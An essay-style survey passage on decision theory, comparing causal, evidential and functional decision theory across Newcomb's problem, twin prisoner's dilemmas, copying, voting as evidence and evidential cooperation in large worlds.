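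Neal also argues that only a detailed simulation of your thoughts could predict you almost perfectly, and that CDT would then recommend taking one box. If the simulation is conscious, you can't tell whether you are the real chooser or the simulated one. Suppose the two are equally likely and you care about the money the real one gets. Taking one box gains $1,000,000 if you are the simulation, because your choice causes the predictor to fill the box, and loses $1,000 if you are real. The average gain is $499,500. On this view, you don't need FDT to justify taking one box when the predictor is almost perfect, which seems to be the case that suits FDT best.

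This argument doesn't carry over to selfish twins. Even if you don't know which twin you are, cooperating only causes the *other* one to get the million, so CDT still recommends defecting. Neal accepts this and defends it with a story about embezzlers who face a prisoner's dilemma in pairs. If each pair comes from a single group, and some groups are more cooperative than others, cooperators may do better on average. Neal thinks you should still defect, because you don't control which group you are in. FDT would tell you to treat the other members' choices as depending on yours if you share a way of reasoning, but not if you merely share a habit. In practice, few people could tell which of these they shared.

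*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) offers a way to treat similarity between agents as a matter of degree. It describes an agent that includes itself in its model of the world and weighs many hypotheses about that world. In some of these hypotheses, other agents share parts of its procedure, as AI systems built from the same base model or organisms with common genes might. The agent can learn from evidence how closely others resemble it. The paper applies this idea to the twin prisoner's dilemma.

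Thinking in degrees also helps with another of MacAskill's objections. Suppose a physical process affects both your choice and the contents of the box, and that process gradually becomes more like a predictor. At some point, a tiny physical change would make FDT switch from recommending two boxes to recommending one. A defender could answer that s, the probability that two procedures are the same, rises gradually, and that any theory of this kind changes its verdict when a number crosses a threshold. But this answer still requires a fact about whether the procedures are the same.

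### Verdicts that seem to harm the agent

CDT and EDT agents update on an observation and then compare acts. An FDT agent instead asks what her procedure should output in response to that observation, and she counts the effects of that output even in cases where she would have observed something else.

Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent and you can see the million. The predictor, who is right 99% of the time, put it there if she expected you to leave the $1,000 when you saw both boxes full. CDT and EDT both recommend taking both boxes. FDT recommends leaving the $1,000, because people whose procedure outputs "one box" average about $990,000, compared with about $11,000 for those whose procedure outputs "two boxes".

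Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. You are dying in the desert, and a driver who is very good at detecting lies will rescue you only if you are going to pay her $1,000 in town. Once you are in town, paying no longer benefits you. A selfish agent who follows CDT or EDT wouldn't pay, so the driver leaves that agent behind. Many people think you should pay, and Yudkowsky and Soares see no relevant difference between this and leaving the $1,000 in the transparent box. One possible difference is that you owe the driver something, and they allow that this may influence people's intuitions.

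Gratitude plays no role in MacAskill's example "Bomb". You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take that box. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor put the bomb in Left because she predicted you would take Right, and she errs only once in a trillion trillion cases. You are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict you again. FDT recommends taking Left. MacAskill thinks any acceptable theory must tell you to take the better option when you know exactly what each option will bring.

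The description does not specify what the predictor's simulation of you saw. If it saw no bomb, a bomb in front of you means the predictor has made her rare mistake, and you can take Right without giving up anything. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) closes this loophole by having the predictor ask what you would do on seeing the bomb. FDT still recommends Left in that version.

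Demski replies that we should judge a way of choosing by how well it does across the whole set-up, including the chance of ever seeing a bomb. People who would take Right pay $100 almost every time, while those who would take Left pay nothing and die once in 10²⁴ cases. Left is therefore the better policy unless burning to death is worse than losing $10²⁶. This is a convincing reason to be the kind of person who takes Left, if you could choose that before the prediction, but a much less convincing reason to take Left when you are looking at the bomb.

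Schwarz makes the same complaint about blackmail. If paying $1 would save you from ruin and nobody will ever blackmail you again, you should surely pay, yet FDT can recommend refusing because blackmailers tend not to target people who refuse. Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises, but disputes the claim that FDT agents do better. Among people already facing blackmail, those who pay do better, so FDT agents have an advantage only if one also counts how rarely they are blackmailed.

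In another of Schwarz's cases, you are deciding whether to have children, which would make you miserable. Your father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, you might not exist, and you would rather exist miserably than not at all. So FDT recommends having children, although your decision can't affect your own birth. In the discussion of *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory*, one defender accepts this verdict, arguing that the agents who do best on average would have children. But if you had the same father and followed CDT yourself, you would exist and avoid the misery.

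Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that FDT does best in "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends on how the agent behaves and not on how she reaches her decision. They concede they can't yet define fairness precisely. They add that CDT advises people to stop using CDT in future problems of this kind, which they think a correct theory of rationality shouldn't do. MacAskill answers that we should assess acts and characters separately. Even if defecting is rational on a particular occasion, it may be best to be someone who cooperates, because other people can often tell what you are like.

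Schwarz points out that people can also cooperate because they care about each other. Suppose two prisoners each get one year if both stay silent and five if both confess, while a lone confessor goes free and the other gets ten. If you care about both sentences equally, you want the lowest total. If the other prisoner stays silent, the total is two years if you stay silent and ten if you confess. If the other confesses, the total is ten either way. Silence never makes the total worse, and you don't have to treat the other's choice as depending on yours to see this.

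### When the past settles what you do

Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, also tries to combine the strengths of CDT and EDT, but without appealing to procedures. On Kment's account, the right rule depends on whether you think facts you can't affect, such as the past and the laws of nature, already determine what you will do.

Kment first rejects the idea that you should choose the act most likely to *cause* a good outcome. If Mary is certain to improve the world by pressing her button later, pressing yours first would make you the cause without making the world any better.

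Looking only at what would have happened otherwise can also lead you astray, as a bet devised by Ahmed shows. You are certain that the past and the laws of nature determine everything you do, and you win or lose money according to whether they rule out your raising your arm:

| | They rule out raising your arm | They don't |
|---|---|---|
| Raise your arm | $10 | −$1 |
| Keep it down | $1 | −$10 |

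You can't affect the past or the laws, and raising your arm pays $9 more in each column, so standard CDT recommends raising it. But you are certain to lose $1 if you raise it, because then nothing ruled out your raising it, and certain to win $1 if you keep it down. Ahmed and Kment both think you should keep it down.

Kment's explanation is that you should hold fixed the facts you can't affect, and evaluate an act only on the assumption that those facts allow it. This leads to a weighted average:

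U(A) = w × EV(A) + (1 − w) × CV(A)

Here w is your probability that the unaffected facts determine whether you do A, given that they leave A possible. EV(A) is A's value under the evidential rule if those facts do determine whether you do it, and CV(A) is its value under the causal rule if they don't. In Newcomb's problem, you should take one box if you are certain that those facts determine your choice, and both boxes if you are certain that they don't. If you are unsure, the answer depends on your probabilities.

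The formula also applies to the twins. Suppose w is the same for both acts, and you are sure that your twin will match you if the past determines your choice. Cooperating then beats defecting by 999,000w − 1,000(1 − w), which is positive if w is above 0.001. So even a slight suspicion that the past determines your choice would make cooperation rational.

This approach avoids impossible suppositions and doesn't require a test for when two procedures are the same. But it makes the rationality of cooperating depend on a question about determinism that most people can't settle. It also brings back some of EDT's problems. Someone certain that the past determines her choices should follow EDT, so she should pay when the letter about the termites arrives.

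## When to want another agent's choice to follow your own

An evidentialist who meets her twin in the prisoner's dilemma should cooperate, and so should someone who follows functional decision theory. Whether either should be glad to be playing her twin is a separate question, similar to the one about the two beaches, except that the good outcome is now another agent's cooperation. The answer depends mainly on what the other player would have done if the two were not alike.

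### A partner who may copy you

Suppose you play the usual game, in which you get 3 if both players cooperate, 1 if both defect, 5 if only you defect and 0 if only you cooperate. With probability k your partner is a copier, whose choice is certain to match yours. Otherwise your partner chooses independently and cooperates with probability q. As with two runs of one program, neither choice affects the other. On the evidential rule, your options are worth:

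Cooperate: 3k + 3q(1 − k)

Defect: k + (1 + 4q)(1 − k)

With a copier, you gain 2 by cooperating. With an independent partner, you lose 2 by cooperating if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, which is an average loss of 1 + q. So cooperating is better if 2k is greater than (1 + q)(1 − k), or in other words if:

k > (1 + q)/(3 + q)

The threshold rises from 1/3 if an independent partner would certainly defect to 1/2 if they would certainly cooperate.

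This tells you how to play, but not whether you should want a copier. For that, you need the value of the better option in each case:

| | k = 0 | k = 0.25 | k = 0.5 | k = 0.75 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 3 |
| q = 0.2 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 3 |
| q = 0.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.25 | 2.63 | 3 |
| q = 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

If your partner would otherwise defect, the best you can get is the larger of 1 and 3k. Raising k never hurts you, and it helps once k is above a third. If your partner would otherwise cooperate, the best you can get falls from 5 to 3 as k rises to one half, then stays at 3. So a self-interested player should want a partner who copies in the first case but not in the second.

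The medicine delivery had the same structure. Your partner's cooperation is hopeless if they are sure to defect, guaranteed if they are sure to cooperate, and decisive if they are a perfect copier. These situations are worth 1, 5 and 3 to you, so the decisive one again comes between the other two. When you defect, your partner's cooperation is worth 5 − 1 = 4 to you. With a copier, you give up 5 − 3 = 2 of that, because you have to cooperate as well. The rule for comparing a drive with an unreliable van then implies that you should prefer a perfect copier to an independent partner if q, the probability that the independent partner cooperates, is below 1 − 2/4, or one half.

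When a partner copies you imperfectly, the link between your choices can be strong enough to make cooperation rational but too weak to be worth having. Suppose q is 0.2 and k is 0.45. Cooperating is then worth 1.68 and defecting 1.44, so you should cooperate. But a partner with no likeness to you would have been worth 1.8.

A selfish player's ideal partner would do the opposite of whatever she did, so that she could defect and collect 5. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld doubts that agents could arrange this by rewriting themselves to do the opposite of what others do. An agent that adopted this rule would have to cooperate whenever the others defected. And if the others already tended to choose as it did, its decision to adopt the rule would be evidence that they were adopting it too.

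A copier is unwelcome only if you hope to exploit a cooperative partner. Suppose you care equally about both players' payoffs. The total is 6 if both cooperate, 5 if one does and 2 if neither does, so you should always cooperate, and the expected total is then 5 + q + k(1 − q). A higher chance of being copied, k, raises this total unless q is 1, when it makes no difference. You therefore have no reason to avoid a copier, just as someone who doesn't mind the drive loses nothing if the delivery depends on her.

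### The causal decision theorist's partner

A causal decision theorist defects whatever k is. If she knows this about herself, she should expect a copier to defect too. She meets cooperation only if her partner is independent and happens to cooperate, so her expected payoff is:

1 + 4q(1 − k)

This never rises as k increases. It stays at 1 if q is 0 and falls from 5 to 1 if q is 1. So she never gains from a partner who copies her, and she loses if that partner might have cooperated independently.

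The model treats q as given, but if your partner is an ordinary player facing the same choice, q depends on how such players reason. In *Magical thinking*, Daley and Sadowski (2017) analyse a model of the same form in which each player has her own k, players with a high k cooperate, and q is the share of players who do. If values of k are spread evenly between 0 and 1, players in this game cooperate when their k is above about 0.44, so about 56% of them cooperate. They also show that one can infer the k a player is acting on from her choices across many prisoner's dilemmas, if those choices satisfy certain conditions.

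They treat a positive k as a mistake, the "magical thinking" of their title, though they note that an evidentialist would behave the same way. *Dependency Equilibria Extending Nash Equilibria to Entangled Belief Systems* answers this kind of charge by pointing out that two choices can be correlated through a common cause, without either influencing the other. This defends the evidentialist's belief that the choices are correlated, but it does not yet justify her choice to cooperate.

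### Changing your rule before the copying

Her position is different if she can change how she makes decisions before anyone copies her. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a program that follows CDT and will play a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Suppose the program can rewrite itself on Monday, someone copies it on Tuesday, both programs can rewrite themselves on Wednesday, and they play on Thursday.

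On Monday, CDT recommends that the program rewrite itself to cooperate, because the change will cause the copy to cooperate too. If the program hasn't done so by Wednesday, CDT recommends that it leave itself alone, because a change would no longer affect the copy. Yet the copy is running the same code on the same inputs, so it would make the same change.

In the copying model, let k be the probability that someone will build your partner from a scan of you taken tomorrow. A causal decision theorist who can bind herself today should commit to cooperating if k is above (1 + q)/(3 + q), the same threshold above which an evidentialist would cooperate. So she can benefit from being copied if the copying hasn't happened yet.

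Instead of preparing for each such case separately, she can adopt a general rule today, which is to do whatever she would have committed herself today to doing in that situation. Arbital's *Son of CDT* describes a successor agent built on this rule. In Newcomb's problem, the successor takes one box if the predictor studied the successor itself, but takes both if the predictor studied the original agent and worked out what successor it would create. This is because the successor counts only correlations that arise from its own creation.

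Soares and Fallenstein think this is a serious weakness, and illustrate it with a case they call "retro blackmail". A researcher has a copy of a trading program's original code. She can release a virus that will cost her and the program $150 million each unless the program pays her $100 million. She will release it only if she is confident that the program will pay. After she obtains the code, but before she decides, the program can rewrite itself so that it will never pay. If it is going to do this, she can predict it from the original code, and she won't release the virus.

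CDT recommends against the change, because the researcher based her prediction on the old code and nothing the program does now will affect the prediction. If the program is sure that she will release the virus anyway, CDT says it should even be willing to pay $49 million to *avoid* becoming unable to pay the ransom, since paying the ransom saves it $50 million. Adopting the successor's rule beforehand wouldn't help, because the code she uses still predates the rule.

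A causal decision theorist can reply that acting differently on Monday and Wednesday isn't inconsistent, because she can affect her copy only on Monday. This seems right, but it is harder to explain why the date of a scan should matter so much when her copy is equally like her in both cases.

### What an evidentialist would hand on

An evidentialist also has reason to change her rule, and what she changes it to depends just as much on when she does so. In *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, Finnveden imagines that Alice and Bob each build an agent to play on their behalf. Each agent can pay $1 to send the other side $10. Alice and Bob can each choose a design that always defects or one that reasons evidentially. The evidential design will cooperate, because it expects any agent of the same design to choose as it does. Alice thinks there is a 50% chance that Bob will build the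 cooperative design, but doesn't think her choice of design is evidence about his choice or about what his agent will do.

If Alice builds the cooperative design, she expects to receive $5 on average and pay $1, for a gain of $4. If she builds the defector, she expects to gain $5, so she chooses the defector, even though the cooperative agent would have had a good evidential reason to cooperate. Finnveden concludes that an evidentialist wants her successor to help agents whose choices were correlated with her own when she chose the successor, rather than agents whose choices will be correlated with the successor's.

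This conclusion assumes that nobody can observe or predict anyone else's choice. If Alice and Bob could inspect each other's agents, building the cooperative one would be much better for both.

### Paying to learn about the link

Suppose you think your partner is equally likely to be a perfect copier or independent, and that an independent partner would defect. Cooperating then gets you 1.5 on average, and defecting gets you 1. If you could find out which kind you had, you would cooperate with a copier and get 3, or defect against an independent partner and get 1. That averages 2, so the information is worth 0.5 to you.

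Finnveden finds that the same holds when both players can investigate. Each can pay $1 to send the other $3, and a test will show whether the link between them is strong or weak. One player's paying raises the other's probability of paying by 0.5 if the link is strong, but by only 0.1 if it is weak. Under the evidential rule, paying is worthwhile only if this increase is above 1/3. If the two results are equally likely, always paying loses 10 cents on average, while paying only when the link is strong gains 25 cents. Each player should therefore be willing to spend up to 25 cents on the test.

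Evidence about what the other player has *chosen*, by contrast, removes an evidentialist's reason to cooperate. Oesterheld describes a version of Hofstadter's game in which each of twenty players either gives every other player $2 or takes $5 for herself. Each gets $38 if everyone gives and $5 if everyone takes. Suppose you are on your way to post your reply when a postal worker, whose predictions are almost always right, tells you that 18 of the other 19 players will take the $5. You should then take it too. But the postal worker has told the other players much the same thing, which is why nearly all of them are taking it. Each player benefits from acting on the news, but they would all be better off if nobody had heard it.

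An evidentialist should therefore pay to learn how strongly her choice is linked to her partner's, but she may do well to pay to avoid learning what her partner has done. It can be hard to learn one without the other. Her partner's diary, for example, might show both that the two of them think alike and that her partner has decided to defect.

The links don't have to run both ways. In another of Finnveden's cases, Alice, Bob and Carol can each pay $1 to send $3 to either of the others. Alice's choice is evidence about Bob's, Bob's about Carol's and Carol's about Alice's, each raising the probability of a matching choice by 0.5, but there are no links in the other direction. Each of them should help the person whose choice is evidence about their own, so Alice should help Carol. The matching act for Bob is then to help Alice, so she gains 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 on average. If she helped Bob,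 whose choice follows hers, the matching act for him would be to help Carol, which does nothing for Alice.

Now suppose that each link is equally likely to be perfect or absent, independently of the others, and that for 10 cents Alice can find out about any one of them. These are her average gains if Bob follows the corresponding policy whenever her link to him is real:

| Alice's policy | Average gain |
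|---|---|
| Help Carol without checking | $0.50 |
| Help Carol only if Alice's choice is evidence about Bob's | $0.15 |
| Help Carol only if Carol's choice is evidence about Alice's | $0.90 |

The second policy does badly because Bob follows it too, so he helps Alice only if his choice is evidence about Carol's, and Alice gains nothing from that condition. Under the third, Bob helps Alice only if her choice is evidence about his. She loses nothing from this condition, because if her choice weren't evidence about his, she couldn't have gained by influencing him anyway. So Alice should investigate whose choices are evidence about hers, and not whose choices hers are evidence about. Finnveden calls this conclusion wild and still finds it puzzling, but the arithmetic is sound if we assume that nobody predicts anyone else.

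### Whether the link has a true strength

Paying for evidence about k makes sense only if k has a true value to discover. If your partner is a machine that copies your move with a fixed probability, k is a fact about the machine, but there may be no such fact if your partner is a person who thinks somewhat like you.

In the copying model, k equals the difference between two probabilities: the probability that your partner cooperates if you do, and the probability that they cooperate if you don't. You will either cooperate or defect, so what happens can test only one of the two. Suppose two advisers have studied your partner:

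| | Partner cooperates if you do | Partner cooperates if you defect | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First adviser | 0.9 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Second adviser | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.7 | 4.2 |

The first adviser puts k at 0.6 and tells you to cooperate, while the second puts it at 0.1 and tells you to defect. If you and your partner both cooperate, both advisers predicted this equally well. They disagree only about what would have happened if you had defected. If you and your partner are both deterministic, there may be no fact about that beyond the one choice each of you was always going to make.

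Statistics on other pairs of players would help, but they wouldn't settle the matter, because you would have to decide which group you and your partner belong to. The rate at which cooperators meet cooperators could differ among people of your age, people who have read Hofstadter, and people who have thought about the problem for as long as you have. Oesterheld notes the further difficulty that correlations between decisions make sense only as degrees of belief. Two copies that always cooperate show no correlation in the data, because neither ever does anything else, yet you can tell what one will do by seeing what the other does.

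One could instead compare the advisers' methods. If the first adviser's method has done better on many other questions whose answers later became known, it deserves more trust on this one. Doctors, for example, reason this way when they judge a drug's effect on a patient from what happened to others, since they never find out how that patient would have done without it. But if an adviser using the method learns enough to predict your partner's choice outright, your own choice is no longer evidence of what your partner will do.

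Finnveden's test of the link could therefore mean either of two things. It might reveal whether Bob reasons the same way as Alice. Or, if Alice already knows everything relevant about them both but is unsure what to infer from it, the test would show only what she would conclude after more thought. Oesterheld suspects that the strength of a correlation depends on an agent's prior beliefs, but still thinks it makes more sense to speak of a correct answer about how strong it is. If there isn't one, two evidentialists with the same evidence could disagree about whether to cooperate with the same partner without either making a mistake.

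## Elections and large universes: many agents who choose alike

The strength of the link between two people's choices may be hard to judge, but it matters less when many people are linked. A choice that is very slight evidence about each of a million other people can be strong evidence about what they will do in total. In an election, the most familiar example, a vote has some chance of deciding the result and may also be evidence of how other people will vote.

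### The chance of a decisive vote

The standard economic model of voting counts only the benefit to the voter, so voting looks like a waste. Someone who cares equally about everyone has more at stake. Her vote is less likely to decide the election in a large country than in a small one, but the result also affects more people. *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome* (Barnett 2020) shows when the larger stakes make up for the smaller chance.

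Let N be the number of citizens, b the average benefit to each if the better candidate wins, c the cost of voting, and d the chance that your vote is decisive. A decisive vote either breaks a tie or creates one. If a coin toss settles ties, such a vote raises the better candidate's chance of winning by one half. The expected benefit of voting is therefore:

½ × b × N × d

If d is at least 1/N, the expected benefit is at least ½b, however large the country is. Voting is then worthwhile if b is more than twice c. For example, the US government collects about $10,000 in tax per citizen each year. If one candidate would spend it 5% more efficiently, b is $500 for a single year, and a vote is worth at least $250 to the public.

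To show that d is often as high as 1/N, Barnett makes two assumptions about the votes other people cast:

- The leading candidate is at least as likely to get exactly half of them as to get any particular smaller share.
- If the leading candidate fails to get a majority, there is at least a 50% chance that she comes within ten percentage points of her opponent.

Suppose that a million other people are certain to vote, and that the underdog has a 10% chance of winning. The argument then goes like this:

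1. There is at least a 10% chance that the leader fails to get a majority.
2. So there is at least a 5% chance that she gets between 45% and 50% of the vote.
3. About 50,000 vote totals fall in that range, and an exact tie is at least as likely as any of the others.
4. So the chance of a tie is at least 0.05/50,000, or one in a million.

In general, if u is the chance of an upset, d is at least 10u/N. If both candidates are equally likely to win, each voter has at least five times the chance she needs.

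Both assumptions are modest. Barnett found twelve upsets in US Senate races from 2010 to 2018, of which eleven were within ten points. The assumption about ties could fail in odd cases, but voters rarely face them. For example, if one poll puts a candidate at 55%, another puts her at 45%, and you know that exactly one of them is fraudulent, a tie is less likely than either of those results.

Barnett's conclusion contradicts a well-known calculation by the philosopher Jason Brennan. In Brennan's example, the better candidate's victory is worth $33 billion, and each of about 122 million voters independently has a 50.5% chance of supporting her. A vote for her is then worth about $4.77 × 10⁻²⁶⁵⁰ in expectation. But the result is almost certain when millions of people vote independently with known probabilities. Brennan's model gives the other candidate less than one chance in 10²⁶⁵² of winning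 or tying, and nobody should be that sure about a candidate who is one point ahead. If the other candidate has even a 10% chance, the same vote is worth at least $135.

Barnett uses an argument from Derek Parfit to answer people who still feel that they can ignore a chance of one in 100 million. The argument is about nuclear engineers who ignore any risk of one in a million. If their reactors have 1,000 components, and each has a one-in-a-million chance per day of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe within 1,000 days is about 63%. This is a good reason not to ignore small chances when the stakes are high. It won't persuade a voter who is risk averse about the difference she makes, since her vote will almost certainly change nothing.

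Barnett's argument is much weaker in places where one party nearly always wins. With a 1% chance of an upset, it shows only that d is at least 0.1/N, so b would have to be more than twenty times c. *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* makes this objection using New Jersey in 2020, where *The Economist* gave Joe Biden well over a 99% chance of winning. The US electoral system further reduces such voters' influence, because a single vote in New Jersey can change who becomes president only if the state is tied and the other states haven't already decided the election. If a safe Democratic state is tied, the Republican has probably won easily elsewhere. By contrast, a voter in a swing state has, by one estimate, roughly a one in ten million chance of deciding the whole election, about thirty times what Barnett's condition requires.

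In some cases, nobody has any chance of being decisive. In *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, Hedden imagines infinitely many people, each with a switch. Everyone goes to heaven if only finitely many people flip their switches, and everyone goes to hell if infinitely many do. One person's flip cannot turn a finite number into an infinite one, so each person can flip their switch without making the result any worse. Someone who cares only about making a difference therefore has no reason to leave their switch alone, even though everyone's fate depends on what people do together.

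### A vote as evidence

An evidentialist in New Jersey can ignore whether her vote will be decisive and ask whether the better candidate is more likely to win given that she votes than given that she stays at home. *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* argues that the answer is often yes. Supporters of the same party tend to resemble one another in education, background and reasons for voting, so her voting is some evidence that similar people in swing states will vote too.

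A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose that two million people in swing states share your outlook, and that you know as much about their turnout as you would from a random poll of 10,000 of them. If you count yourself as one more person in the poll, your estimate of their turnout will be about 0.01 percentage points, or 200 votes, higher when you vote than when you don't. If each extra vote has one chance in ten million of deciding the election, 200 votes have about one chance in 50,000.

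In general, if there are M people like you and your information is worth a poll of n people, your vote is evidence of about M/(n + 1) other votes like it. This helps answer the objection that a single vote tells you nothing when you already have polls and past results. More information makes your vote weaker evidence, but that information has to be worth a poll of nearly two million people before your vote indicates less than one other vote. Polls can also strengthen the link between your vote and other people's, for instance by showing that they are weighing the same considerations as you.

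The model assumes that you are a typical member of the group and learn about the group only when you act. If you have been looking forward to voting for weeks, you already have most of the evidence, and going to the polls adds little. People do seem to treat their own choices as informative, though. According to research cited in the paper, people who behave in a certain way tend to think the behaviour is more common than others think it is. Their estimates also tend to become more accurate when someone asks what they would do themselves.

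### Opponents and like-minded voters

News about turnout can also be bad. If you vote because the election has become exciting, supporters of the other candidate are probably excited too. Suppose your vote indicates 200 more votes for each side. These extra votes cancel out, and your only remaining reason to vote is the chance that your vote will be decisive.

*Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* replies that the two effects are unlikely to cancel exactly. This is true, but it doesn't show which side gains. If your vote is evidence of 200 more votes for your candidate and 250 more for the other, then under the evidential rule you should stay at home. The paper accepts some strange results of this kind, such as that an undecided voter who always turns out to have backed the loser should vote for the candidate she thinks is worse.

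It also shows that most people can't be in her position. Suppose there are ten voters, and her choice is a sign that each of the other nine will do the opposite. Then those nine tend to agree with one another, so each one's choice is a sign that eight people will do the same and only she will do the opposite. But an ordinary party supporter still needs a reason to think that her vote says more about her own side's turnout than about the other side's. If a promise to raise taxes on the rich brings her to the polls, it may also bring out people who oppose it.

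Another worry is that few people vote for an evidentialist's reasons. *The Best Case for Voting*, a 2015 blog post by Chappell, describes an election in which 90% of the population votes without much thought, each with a 55% chance of choosing the bad candidate over the good one. The other 10% are utilitarians, who vote only if it will help. If they stay at home, the bad candidate gets votes from 49.5% of the population and the good one from 40.5%. If they all vote, the good candidate gets 50.5%. No single utilitarian would change the result, but together they almost certainly can. Since not all of them are needed, the best plan may be for each to roll a hundred-sided die and vote if it lands on 91 or lower.

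Chappell's utilitarians vote because each is willing to play a part in the best joint plan and knows that the others are too. Chappell suspects that fewer than 100 people actually accept this theory, and they don't all know about one another. He suggests that a looser version may still work, in which you regard many ordinary citizens as like-minded and trust them to do their part.

Whether an evidentialist can rely on such a large group depends on why she votes. If she votes out of party loyalty, her vote is evidence about other loyal supporters. If she would have stayed home without an argument about correlated choices, her vote is evidence mainly about people who are moved by such arguments. In that case, the model with two million similar voters would greatly overstate her influence.

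However, even a small group might be enough. Suppose there are 100 such people, of whom 20 live in swing states, and that your voting makes each of them one percentage point more likely to vote. That adds an expected 0.2 votes in the swing states. If the better candidate is worth $500 to each of about 330 million people, $165 billion is at stake, and a swing-state vote with a one in ten million chance of securing it is worth $16,500. Your vote in New Jersey is then good news worth about $3,300, even if it has no chance of being decisive. So the small size of the group is less of a problem than the possibility that opponents are responding to the same things. Like Barnett's calculation, this one values swing-state votes by their chance of being decisive.

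### Rio and Renzo as a single choice

Links between agents' choices can also remove a reason for caution. Rio and Renzo each preferred Safe, which does 1.5 units of good, to Risky, which does either 0 or 4. But if each treats the two choices as one, both choosing Risky guarantees a total of 4 units, while both choosing Safe guarantees only 3, so they no longer have that reason to choose Safe.

That depends on a convenient feature of the case, which is that one project succeeds whenever the other fails. Suppose instead that each risky project has an independent 50% chance of success, and that some number of agents like Rio all make the same choice. Each agent takes the square root of the total good they do together, which is a way of being cautious about their joint contribution. The expected scores are:

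| Agents who choose alike | All choose Safe | All choose Risky |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.22 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.73 | 1.71 |
| 3 | 2.12 | 2.24 |
| 10 | 3.87 | 4.41 |

One or two agents should choose Safe, though for two the choice is close. Three or more should choose Risky. Agents in larger groups dislike risk just as much, but when there are many independent projects, about half will probably succeed, so Risky will probably do more good in total than Safe.

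### Risk in a large universe

Wilkinson generalizes this into an argument that an evidentialist must be neutral about risk in moral decisions. The universe probably contains a vast number of other decision-makers, many of whom face choices like yours. If you choose a risky act with a higher average value over a safe one, you learn that many of them are doing the same. Their results matter morally as much as yours, however far away they are. An evidentialist should therefore compare a huge number of safe acts with a huge number of risky ones, and by the law of large numbers, the risky acts will almost certainly do more good in total.

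The links don't have to be perfect, and some can be negative. Suppose 1,000 agents face Rio's choice, and 600 will do what you do while 400 will do the opposite. If you choose Risky, the expected total is 600 × 2 + 400 × 1.5 = 1,800. If you choose Safe, it is 600 × 1.5 + 400 × 2 = 1,700. Risky is better as long as the agents who match you outnumber those who do the opposite. Wilkinson thinks we should expect them to, because it would be surprising to find that you were an exception in the universe.

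With a finite number of agents, some cautious agents still prefer safe projects. Suppose an agent's utility function is u(d) = 1 − e^(−d), where d is the total good the agents do. She values one risky project as much as a guaranteed 0.67 units or so, and n independent risky projects n times as much. Each safe project is worth 1.5 units to her, so she prefers safe projects however many agents there are. Agents with other attitudes to risk may also stay cautious if there aren't enough others like them.

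Wilkinson closes this gap by appealing to cosmology. Several leading theories imply that the universe is infinite and contains infinitely many agents in your situation. The total amount of good is then infinite whatever you choose, so Wilkinson compares outcomes by drawing a growing sphere around any point and adding up the value inside it. One outcome is better than another if its total eventually becomes higher and stays higher, wherever the sphere is centred. By this test, infinitely many independent risky acts are certain to turn out better than infinitely many safe ones, so even the most cautious person should prefer the risky acts.

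St Jules has pointed out that the agents' results may be correlated as well as their choices. Suppose the risky projects all depend on the same untested theory, so that they all succeed or all fail. With n agents, the total is 0 or 4n. Under the square-root rule, Risky scores ½ × √(4n) = √n, while Safe scores √(1.5n), which is about 22% more however many agents there are.

Wilkinson allows for some dependence of this kind and cites a version of the law of large numbers that still holds if the correlation between results fades with distance. Such fading is plausible for local luck, such as the weather on the day of a rescue, but much less plausible when the doubt is about a general fact. If you aren't sure whether insects can suffer, for example, distant agents who protect similar creatures may be right or wrong along with you. So an evidentialist may have no reason to worry about bad luck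 in her own case, but can still be cautious about mistakes that everyone like her would share.

The argument doesn't affect causal decision theorists, who can be as cautious as they like. Wilkinson acknowledges that someone who is sure that caution is reasonable in moral decisions could treat the argument as a reason to reject evidential decision theory.

### Cooperation with agents you will never meet

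Oesterheld's idea of multiverse-wide cooperation, now better known as evidential cooperation in large worlds, extends this reasoning from agents who want the same thing to agents who want different things. It combines the views that the universe is very large and that you should cooperate with someone who reasons as you do. If you give some weight to what distant agents value, that is evidence that they are giving some weight to what you value.

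Suppose you care about forests, and a distant agent who thinks like you cares about music. Each of you can work on your own goal, which gives you 10 units of value and the other nothing, or on a compromise, which gives each of you 7. If you are certain to choose alike, each of you gets 10 by working on your own goal and 14 by compromising. If you aren't certain, compromising loses you 3 units from your own work and gains you 7 times the increase in the chance that the other agent compromises too. It is worthwhile if that increase is above 3/7, or about 43 percentage points.

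Suppose there are 43 such agents besides you, each with a different goal, and when any one of you compromises, each of the others gains 7. You still lose 3 by compromising. If your compromise makes each of the others one percentage point more likely to compromise, your expected gain from them is 43 × 0.01 × 7 = 3.01, so compromising is worthwhile. With billions of agents, a much weaker link would be enough.

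You can cooperate in this way without communicating with the other agents or even knowing where they are. But you need some idea of what they value to tell what would count as a compromise. Your choice must also be evidence about what agents with different values choose. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, suggests that agents may be much more closely correlated with those who share their values.

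If so, compromising could be a bad idea. Suppose that, besides the 43 agents, there are 100 others who care about forests as you do, and that your compromise makes each of them 50 percentage points more likely to compromise. About 50 more of them will then do 7 units of good for forests instead of 10, so you lose 150 units and gain only 3.01 from the 43 agents. Compromise therefore requires more than a large number of distant agents who reason like you. Your decision to compromise must also be strong enough evidence about what the ones with different goals will do.

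### The Evidentialist's Wager

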